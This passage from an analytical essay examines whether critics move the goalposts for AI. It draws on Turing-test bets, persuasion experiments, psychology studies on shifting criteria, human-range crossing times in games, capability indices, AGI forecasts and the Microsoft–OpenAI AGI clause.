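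In 2002, long before any of this, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a much longer Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Under their rules, three judges interview the computer and three people, and each judge spends two hours with each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

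That adds up to 24 hours of interviews. A judge who spends two hours with one candidate is much more likely to find a gap than one who splits five minutes between two candidates. A character who gives five-word answers might get through a short chat but seem very strange by the second hour. So GPT-4.5's success doesn't settle the bet, and someone who now asks for a longer test can point to terms that two people on opposite sides accepted 23 years earlier.

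Other studies have used expert writers or expert judges in simpler tests. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, professional therapists wrote the human replies. Participants read finished replies and couldn't ask questions. They correctly attributed 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, which is little better than guessing. Expert judges did better in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, where specialists in medicine and in the humanities could both identify ChatGPT's essays, mainly from the language and style.

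### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Persuasion doesn't need a critic to judge it, because a persuader succeeds if the audience changes its mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The effects below show how far opinions moved compared with a chat about something unrelated:

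| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | – | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | – | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. All 318 of the researchers' estimates for individual human persuaders were below the AI average.

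The human groups did not rank as their reputations would suggest. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, yet did no better than online workers who had won a tournament. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and debaters train to win over judges with speeches. There is no recognised champion at changing strangers' minds by text, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran their own tournament with 1,154 people to find strong persuaders.

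AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. As with AlphaStar in StarCraft II, the speed-limited version is the better test of skill. But a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down, so the result without limits is a better guide to what voters might face.

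Expert judges might also have disagreed with the audience. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were wrong. A debate judge who knew the subject might have marked a persuader down for false claims that convinced everyone else. That would be a reason to doubt the quality of AI's arguments, but not their effect on people's minds.

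In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might someone the audience already trusts, such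 as a friend or a family doctor.

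## Whether people change their criteria because a machine has met them

Accusing people of moving the goalposts means claiming that they changed their criteria because a machine met them. The disputes over chess, the bar exam and poetry can't settle whether this happened, because they show what critics asked for after a machine did well, but not what they would have asked for if it had done badly. Testing the claim properly takes an experiment that randomly selects who hears about the machine's success.

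### What people call essential to being human

The best-known experiments are in *The AI Effect* (2023), where the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin report five studies with 5,111 people. The idea came from listening to people talk about AlphaGo, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023). Santoro said the conversation kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do, "as if we wanted to reassure ourselves".

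He and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were supposedly shared with AI, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces. The other ten were supposedly distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

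In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Other experiments tested rival explanations, such as that people were thinking of something non-human in human terms, or giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect as the article.

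Simmons doesn't report the size of the shift, and neither do Santoro and Monin in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In a simple comparison of two groups of 400, a difference as small as 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant. A shift of that size would put the average reader of the AI article at about the 56th percentile of those who read about trees. So the effect could be real but too small to notice in an argument.

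Santoro and Monin also expected people who read about AI to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but the participants didn't. So despite its title, the paper didn't find the AI effect that Tesler and McCorduck described. Participants thought logic was as essential as ever and gave more weight to attributes such as love and beliefs. If people treat intelligence the same way, a capable machine would lead them to add requirements without dropping the old ones. Critics do this when they accept that a model passed an exam and then ask whether it can remember what happened a week earlier.

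The experiments measured which traits people call essential to being human, not which humans they compare a machine with. After reading about AI, someone might consider love more essential to being human and still agree that a model that knows more law than most people is above average at law. The participants also hadn't set a standard that a machine then met, so they couldn't have changed one in response. The results make the charge of moving the goalposts somewhat more plausible, but they don't test it.

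Other research suggests that people sometimes make concessions to machines. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models, people considered the attributes of a mind less unique to humans but credited themselves with more of a mind than before. This doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them. A heart, for example, is essential to humans, but pigs have one too. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that people may come to believe, wrongly, that human thought works like a language model. Someone who believed that would have less reason to raise the standard for machines.

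Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known. In 2023 Monin thought the effect was probably growing as news about AI increased, but the SPSP summary raises the question of whether people who use chatbots routinely still feel threatened at all. The list of distinctive attributes may also be out of date. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), 78% of users rated the chatbot they had talked to as empathetic and 75% as conscious. But in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated ChatGPT, one of 26 entities, about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Perhaps a chatbot seems more human just after a conversation than when people rate it in a list that includes ants and chimpanzees.

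### Changing the job to suit the candidate

Studies of hiring come closer to the charge because they look at criteria that people are supposed to apply to a candidate. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people judge streetwise and well-educated applicants for jobs such as police chief. Participants tended to say that the job required whichever quality the man had, although they didn't think he had more of it than a woman with the same description. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

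The 2005 finding has held up badly, though it closely resembles what people accuse AI's critics of doing. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) used a much larger sample to repeat parts of the 2005 study and a 2007 follow-up. The researchers included Uhlmann, who was testing his own work. The original effects didn't replicate, and several went the other way. Male participants slightly favoured female candidates, by about 0.13 standard deviations, while female participants had no consistent preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Of 194 other scientists who forecast the results, 184 predicted that men would discriminate against women.

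Participants who considered themselves especially objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. This could be the same habit of adjusting criteria to suit a preferred group, though a single subgroup is weak evidence. Attitudes may also have changed since 2005, or people may have learned to recognise a study of sexism, as those who had taken part in similar research tended to favour women. Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL* describes a similar outcome for a famous study of hiring in science, which found bias against women, while three much larger replications found bias against men.

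Even if the 2005 results had held up, they would apply only loosely to AI. Participants changed which quality the job required, whereas escalation means requiring more of the same quality. They were more like a critic who stops judging AI by exam results and starts judging it by long-term memory. Participants in a hiring study also usually judge strangers for an imaginary job, while people who argue about AI may have defended a position in public for years.

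### Beliefs and hopes

The replication didn't repeat the part of the 2005 study in which people committed to criteria beforehand. Charles Ebersole's 2019 research on child care, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, provides better evidence on the effect of doing so. Participants evaluated studies comparing home care with day care. Some assigned children to a type of care at random, while others used statistical matching to compare similar children. Participants who hadn't committed to a method tended to reject whichever method produced a result they didn't believe. Those who had said beforehand which method they trusted more didn't show this bias.

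Ebersole's data also help separate the effect of beliefs from that of hopes. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they presumably hoped to be wrong. These participants favoured the evidence that fitted their beliefs, whereas an earlier and much smaller study had found that such people favoured the evidence they hoped for.

If the same is true of AI, a critic who rejects a test after a machine passes it may not be protecting human pride. She may just have been confident that the machine wasn't intelligent, in which case a surprising pass gives her a good reason to doubt the test. Suppose that an intelligent machine is certain to pass a test, and that an unintelligent one passes only if the test is flawed. A sceptic and an enthusiast both think there is a 20% chance that the test is flawed. The sceptic gives the machine a 5% chance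 of being intelligent, so for her the chance of a pass is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.20) = 0.24.

After a pass, her probability that the machine is intelligent should be 0.05/0.24, or 21%, and her probability that the test is flawed should be 0.20/0.24, or 83%. The enthusiast starts with a 50% chance that the machine is intelligent, and the same calculation gives him very different results:

| | Machine is intelligent, before | After the pass | Test is flawed, before | After the pass |
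|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 21% | 20% | 83% |
| Enthusiast | 50% | 83% | 20% | 33% |

The sceptic and the enthusiast agreed about the test until the machine passed it. Now the sceptic wants a new one and the enthusiast doesn't, though neither has reasoned badly or wishfully. But the sceptic should also be about four times as confident as before that the machine is intelligent. This calculation doesn't justify rejecting one test after another while keeping her estimate at 5%.

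### Lower marks for the same work

People who dislike the idea of a capable machine could also keep their criteria and apply them more harshly. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports research in which people gave creative writing lower marks if they believed that AI had written it, and this bias was very hard to remove. Porter and Machery's readers also gave poems lower marks if they believed that AI had written them. In effect, a machine has to meet a higher, unstated standard, because it must write better than a person to get the same mark.

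This bias doesn't extend to everything AI writes. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) predicted that people would mark down relationship advice labelled as AI's. Participants instead rated the AI's advice as better overall than the human advice, even when the labels were swapped. People may care more about who wrote a poem than about who gave them useful advice, but comparing two lines of research can't establish that.

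### The experiment that would settle it

No experiment has come to light in which people set a standard for AI, learn that a machine has met it and then get the chance to revise it. One may exist, and it wouldn't be hard to run:

1. Ask participants which people a system should have to match at some task before it counts as human-level: ordinary adults, professionals or the best in the field. Also ask how likely they think it is that AI can do this, and whether they hope it can.
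2. Decide at random whether each participant sees a result in which a system met their standard or one in which it fell short. Both results can be genuine if they come from different models.
3. Ask again which people a system should have to match, and why.
4. Take other participants through the same steps with human candidates, such as graduates of a new training course.
5. Ask a further group to set the standard only after they have seen the result, to find out whether committing beforehand makes a difference.

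Suppose 40% of participants raise the standard after an AI succeeds and 10% after it fails, a difference of 30 percentage points. For human candidates, the figures are 25% and 10%, a difference of 15 points. The extra 15 points would show that success leads participants to raise the standard more often for AIs than for humans. The usual 80% chance of detecting a gap that size would require about 850 participants across the four groups, roughly as many as in Santoro and Monin's main experiment.

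The extra 15 points could still come from beliefs, since people have less reason to suspect a test when a human passes it. The most informative participants would therefore be those whose hopes and beliefs conflict, such as a translator who thinks AI translates as well as she does but wishes it didn't, or an investor in an AI company who privately doubts that its model is any good. If only the translator raises the standard after a success, hopes are probably the cause, whereas if only the investor does, prior beliefs are the more likely cause.

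### What a motive can and can't show

If the experiment found that people raise the standard because they dislike the result, Belkin would be right that human exceptionalism makes people resist, but each objection would still need an answer. For example, StarCraft fans who were sorry to see professionals lose to AlphaStar had a motive to look for an unfair advantage, but AlphaStar's view of the map did give it one.

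Motives can do more damage by influencing what people choose to check. An auditor who examines only the expenses of colleagues she dislikes may find only real errors and still give a false picture of who makes them. Similarly, a critic who looks for flaws only in the tests that machines pass can be right about every flaw and still misjudge how well machines are doing overall. Tests that machines fail can also have flaws, some of which make the machines look worse than they are.

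People who profit from declaring success have the opposite motive, and may be slow to check a result that makes their product look good. For example, OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and the bar exam matched figures for an unusually weak group of candidates. That doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the group to make its model look good, just as a critic's pride doesn't prove that her objection is bad. But Uhlmann and Cohen described people who redefined a job to suit the candidate they wanted. That description fits a developer who defines AGI by what its own model does well at least as closely as it fits a sceptic.

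Sometimes both sides of a disagreement over the standard have money at stake. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would lose rights once OpenAI announced AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low standard and Microsoft a high one. Neither company's interest was evidence of whether a particular system qualified, so the expert panel was a good idea.

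## What a moving standard does to forecasts and measures of progress

Raising the standard can hide progress even when everyone who raises it has a good reason. Suppose, for example, that people's ability at some task follows a normal distribution, and that an AI system starts level with the median person and then gains one standard deviation a year.

The system reaches the top 10% of people after about 1.3 years and the top 1% after about 2.3. It takes another four years to match the best person among the world's 8 billion, who is about 6.3 standard deviations above the median.

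Now suppose a commentator always asks whether the system matches the next group up. She grants at the start that it matches the median person, and asks about the top 10%. When it gets there, she asks about the top 1%, and then about the best person alive. For more than six years, the answer to her current question is "not yet". Someone who read only her verdicts would think the system was making no progress, although it improves by the same amount every year.

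Numbers can mislead too, depending on which ones people report:

| Years | Share of people the system outperforms | People still ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 1 | 84% | 1.3 billion |
| 2 | 97.7% | 180 million |
| 3 | 99.87% | 11 million |
| 4 | 99.997% | 250,000 |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 2,300 |
| 6 | 99.9999999% | 8 |

In the middle column, progress seems to stall. The system gains 34 percentage points in the first year, about two in the third and almost nothing after that. Progress seems to accelerate in the right-hand column, because the system overtakes about two-thirds of the people ahead of it in the first year and more than 99% of those still ahead in the sixth. A scale based on how rare an ability is, like the one Romero and colleagues propose, would show the same acceleration.

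The model assumes that a single number captures ability, that the system improves at a constant rate, and that the bell curve holds even for the most extreme person in 8 billion, an assumption nobody could check. It also assumes that everyone alive has a meaningful score, though most people have never tried most skilled tasks. A faster system would reach every group sooner, but at any constant rate, going from the top 1% to the best person takes about 1.7 times as long as going from the median to the top 1%. If ability has more extreme outliers than a bell curve, the last part takes even longer.

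### How long earlier systems took

Chess provides an actual rate of progress to compare with the model's. Katja Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) roughly estimates one standard deviation of chess skill at 300 Elo points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), from AI Impacts, the AI forecasting project Grace leads, rates a 1957 program at about 800 points, a beginner's level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2851. Programs therefore gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or one standard deviation every seven years.

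For the first forty of those years, anyone who recorded only whether a program had beaten the world champion in a match would have written "no" every year, even as programs went from beating beginners to beating grandmasters.

AI Impacts has compiled similar histories for other tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
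| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Sorting photographs into categories | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The end points aren't equally demanding. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts the program Chinook as having reached the top because it drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, though it never beat him. The evidence for the start is weaker still, and includes a rise in IBM's share price when the company showed an early program to its shareholders. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) stops at AlphaStar's win over a professional who had finished about thirteenth in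 that year's championship circuit, so the crossing to the best human took longer than 21 years, if it has happened at all.

The three-year figure for photographs is the outlier, and it has the weakest human baseline. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its untrained baseline from five people, mostly friends of the researchers, who took the test without a time limit. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The trained baseline, about 95%, is the score of the better of two researchers who had studied the categories. An AI system passed the untrained median in 2012 with 84.7%, but it still scored below the best of the five. If AI Impacts had used that person's score as the starting point, the crossing would have taken less than three years.

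The human range also partly reflects differences in training. A beginner rated 800 and a champion rated 2851 differ in practice as well as talent, since the champion has spent most of his life on chess. From 2200, roughly professional level, to 2851 is only about 650 points, which the programs would have covered in about 15 years at their average rate, instead of 49 for the full range. How quickly AI crosses the human range therefore depends on whether the range includes people who have hardly practised.

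Even so, the histories count against the once-popular expectation that AI would pass through the human range almost at once. Some writers had argued that it would, because the difference between a dull person and a genius is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes finding that argument very convincing until Grace's data on chess and other games gave evidence against it. Programs also crossed the human range slowly in Go, despite AlphaGo's sudden jump at the end. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that they took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to Ke Jie's.

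Grace didn't assume that general AI would be equally slow. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computer hardware, but a very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggested that doubling a brain might add about 300. If future systems scaled more like brains than like chess programs, they could cross the human range much faster. She called the correlations behind the calculation problematic, and in 2015 there were no large language models to check it against.

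### Placing people on an AI index

Language models have since crossed at least part of the human range in a few years. The best attempt to estimate when these crossings happened starts from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so their scores show which benchmarks are harder. A model that does well on the harder ones gets a higher index score. The index can therefore be used to compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

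An index score says nothing by itself about people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds them by entering groups of humans into the calculation as if they were models. The researchers took human scores from published studies, sorted them into four groups and worked out where each group would fall. They then fitted a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each date, to estimate when AI passed each group:

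| Group | Score | Date the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The first three groups are about one point apart, and AI took 14 or 15 months to cover each point. The top performers are two points above the experts, so the forecast for that step is 29 months. A critic who moved up one group at a time would see the last step take about twice as long as the one before, and might conclude that the rate of progress had halved, when on this trend it hadn't changed. But the rate is constant because the trend is a fitted straight line, so this isn't separate evidence that progress was steady.

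The order of the groups depends on which tests the researchers included. They removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, because those tests were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because researchers mostly give ordinary people common-sense puzzles, on which early models did badly, and give experts hard science questions. The index rates a puzzle as difficult if models fail it, so people who solve it easily get a high score.

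Removing the puzzles is reasonable if the question is about technical and scientific tests, and the researchers limit their claim to those. But the claim that AI passed the average human in 2022 then applies only to the kind of test on which the average human does worst. Humans scored 100% on one of the excluded tests, a set of simple visual puzzles.

The human scores are also sparse, with only two to four for most groups. The top performers' position rests on two scores of 90%, one from the best player on a test of working out where a photograph was taken and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of school competition problems. The forecast's 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out any uncertainty about where the top performers belong, which is probably the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

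A reader commented on the post that its claims clearly weren't true in some sense, since average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The researchers replied that they had never said models could replace these people, and that real experts had taken the tests in limited time and done worse than the leading models.

Both have a point. "AI passed domain experts in 2025" is a claim about questions that chemists answer, though it sounds like one about chemists. But employment is also a poor test of ability. Chess engines have been stronger than every human for about twenty years, and grandmasters still earn a living because people want to watch and learn from other people.

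In August 2026 the same group published a more complicated version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which gives every person and model four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities to different degrees. If *θ*₁ to *θ*₄ are a test-taker's abilities, *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the weights for a particular benchmark, *d* is its difficulty and *g* is the score from pure guessing, the expected score is

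*g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*),

where *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, *g* is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty has *S* = ½ and an expected score of 62.5%.

With four abilities, the question of whether AI has passed domain experts has several answers:

| Ability | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
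|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | – |
| Carrying out long tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Past teams of experts by mid-2027 |
| Solving unfamiliar puzzles | Probably above average humans | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

The fourth ability, answering older kinds of question, gets no forecast, because nobody has given those tests to recent models.

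In the earlier version, AI passed domain experts in 2025, but in this one, every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on science. The researchers attribute this to breadth of recall rather than skill at doing science. On one set of chemistry questions related to weapons, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, probably because the questions cover more chemistry than any one chemist remembers.

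The calculation uses scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so the researchers had to add assumptions before it would converge. One is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at *everything*. This seems roughly right for tests that the experts would find easy, but it means that the ladder of human groups is partly assumed rather than measured. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs converged on a different answer that fits the scores equally well. In that answer, AI is still below the average human at unfamiliar puzzles and about to pass every human group at long tasks.

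### Forecasts with different humans in them

The mapping is a rare case in which only the comparison group changes. It uses the same trend and index for each group, yet the forecast date differs by almost five years between the average human and the top performer.

Most forecasts of AGI aren't this clean. Some forecasters mean a typical person, some a professional better than 90% of colleagues, and others the top experts in every field. The model from the start of this section shows how far apart their dates could be even if they agreed about everything else. Suppose professionals average two standard deviations above the general population at some task, and vary half as much as that population does. The system passes a 90th-percentile professional 2.6 years after it passes the typical person, and a 99th-percentile professional 3.2 years after. The choice between "people" and "professionals"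 in a definition therefore affects the date more than the choice of percentile among professionals.

Matching a top expert at every task on a list means matching everybody less skilled at those tasks too, so a forecaster who keeps the list fixed can't consistently give the top experts an earlier date than the typical person. With dates from different forecasters this check is useless, because the lists differ:

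| Forecast | What the system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass four fixed tests | September 2027 |
| Shane Legg, "minimal AGI" | Do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Pass a harder set of tests, one of them with a robot | November 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers, "high-level machine intelligence" | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
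| The same survey, "full automation of labor" | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The table gives almost no support for concluding that matching better humans will take another twenty years, because its forecasts differ in more than the humans used for comparison. Legg's forecast is one person's, while the two Metaculus medians, from October 2026, summarize forecasts by members of the public. The researchers answered their survey in 2023, before any of the models that reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad existed. The definitions also differ, since some require the machine to be cheap and some require it to handle objects.

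*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains the 69-year gap between the survey's answers about tasks and occupations by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. According to the report, language models drafted most of its text and human researchers checked it, which is a reason to go back to the survey's wording. The two definitions are very close, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a worker can presumably do the worker's whole job. Both questions also compare machines with "human workers", so the comparison group can't explain the gap. Much of it must come from how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation".

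Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition in different ways shifts the answer by 10 to 15 years, two or three times the effect of the comparison group in the Policy Lab's mapping. If one survey gives 2047 and a forecasting site gives 2030, the researchers were not necessarily thinking of more capable humans.

The survey is more useful for comparing one year with the next. Between 2022 and 2023, its median dates moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation, the latter from 2164 to 2116. The wording stayed the same, so a change in definition can't account for either shift. If the organisers had replaced "human workers" with "the best human workers" in 2023 because the first standard had begun to look too easy, the date might well have moved later, and people would have concluded that progress had slowed.

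### The cost of never changing the standard

Freezing the criteria prevents that, but frozen criteria get old. Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI, which dates from around 2020, requires a single system to do four things:

1. pass a Turing test good enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots;
2. get at least 90% on a set of sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
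3. do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, from pictures of the pages;
4. explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The four tests in the Metaculus question once looked like a sensible spread of abilities. One requires only a place in the top quarter at school mathematics, and in 2026 some developers were reporting full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the question was still open, and in late October its median forecast was September 2027, about ten months away.

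The Turing test is a large part of the reason. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to catch the machine out. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations with students and online workers doesn't clearly count. Nobody ever won the silver medal, and the organisers stopped holding the contest after 2019. Somebody would therefore have to run an equivalent test, and Metaculus would have to accept it. Its administrators had already interpreted the rule once, by reading transcripts of old contests to see what the judges used to ask. Fixing the wording doesn't prevent arguments about the standard if the test it refers to no longer exists.

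The Atari game raises a more mundane problem, which is that developers have little reason to attempt it. A company whose model can write software and prove theorems gains very little by showing that it can also explore a forty-year-old video game in under 100 hours, so the forecast now depends partly on whether anyone runs the test. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and once that happens developers have less and less reason to report them. Any long-range question that names particular tests is likely to have this problem.

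A system can also meet the criteria without being general. The question lists four tasks, so a developer could train one network on old SAT papers, pronoun puzzles, chat transcripts and *Montezuma's Revenge*. To guard against this, the question requires a unified system, which should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. A network trained on those explanations too might meet the wording and still not be general in any sense the question was meant to capture.

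Still, keeping the criteria fixed has had some value. Metaculus's median forecast moved more than nine months earlier in about four months, from 23 June 2028 in its June 2026 figures to 3 September 2027 by late October. Because the tests hadn't changed, forecasters must have changed their minds about when a system would pass them or when somebody would run them. A question updated with harder tests would have been more interesting in October but couldn't have shown this change.

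Metaculus deals with the problem by running a second question with harder criteria alongside the first. That keeps the old record intact, although the two labels can mislead. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the order makes sense if forecasters are looking at the actual tests. A superintelligent program might exist for some time before anyone connected it to a robot and had it assemble a model car, which is one of the requirements in the "general" question.

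### Bets and contracts

People who bet on an outcome have to decide in advance what would count as winning, as David Levy did with his chess bet in 1968. Two recent bets about AI show how much the terms matter.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm around the start of 2023, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. Within about three months, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Some readers suspected that the model had seen the answers, which Caplan had published, so he gave it a new midterm, and it got another A. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades but were right this time.

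The second exam was a harder test only in that it ruled out memorised answers. Caplan didn't raise the required grade or ask whether GPT-4 could do as well as a professor. The terms were already public, so any such change would have been obvious, and he would still have owed the money if the later exams had the same result. But Caplan both set and marked the exams, which was a weakness because Barnett had to trust him to grade a machine as he would a student.

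Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made the other bet at the end of 2024, on the ten tasks that Marcus cited in his reply to Jensen Huang. The money goes to charity, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks compare AI with different groups of people. Most people can follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh, but it takes a professional to write a legal brief without inventing cases, or 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three of the tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

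To win the bet, Brundage needs an AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, but only seven are outside the prize-winning group. He therefore needs at least one achievement that would put the AI among the best humans alive. If it did all seven and none of the other three, he would lose, even though it could do everything on the list that nearly all professionals can do.

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI wasn't proof of AGI. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He isn't moving the goalposts, since most of the tasks in the bet he made with Brundage twenty months earlier were open-ended. One of them was to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Marcus's side of the bet looks weaker on that task after Astra's results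 on ARC's games, but those results don't settle it, because the games are small puzzles and the task covers almost any new video game.

Contracts have much larger stakes, and the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI are vaguer. Press reports in late 2024 said that an earlier agreement between the two companies had treated AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This is an odd definition of intelligence, since a successful oil company could meet it, but accountants could check it. The October 2025 agreement instead called for a panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI but, as Scientific American pointed out, left open how the panel would decide.

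Appointing a panel settles who decides, but a panel applying the definition in OpenAI's charter would still have to decide which work and which workers it meant. Its members would probably be experts, and might find a system's work in their own field less impressive than an ordinary employer would. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have kept rights until 2032 to models developed after AGI, so a declaration would have changed its relationship with OpenAI without ending it.

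Such a panel would see evidence like Astra's test scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. To apply the charter, the panel would also need to know how people who do this work would score, and how much of the economy consists of such tasks.

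Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra and AGI had few consequences for him, and OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal claim would have gone to the panel, which could have rejected it.

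## How to tell a refinement from an evasion

People redefined words to rescue their claims long before they argued about machines. The best-known example is a story by the philosopher Antony Flew, which Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* quotes. A nationalistic Scotsman reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, near London, and says that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about an even worse man in Aberdeen, and says that no *true* Scotsman would.

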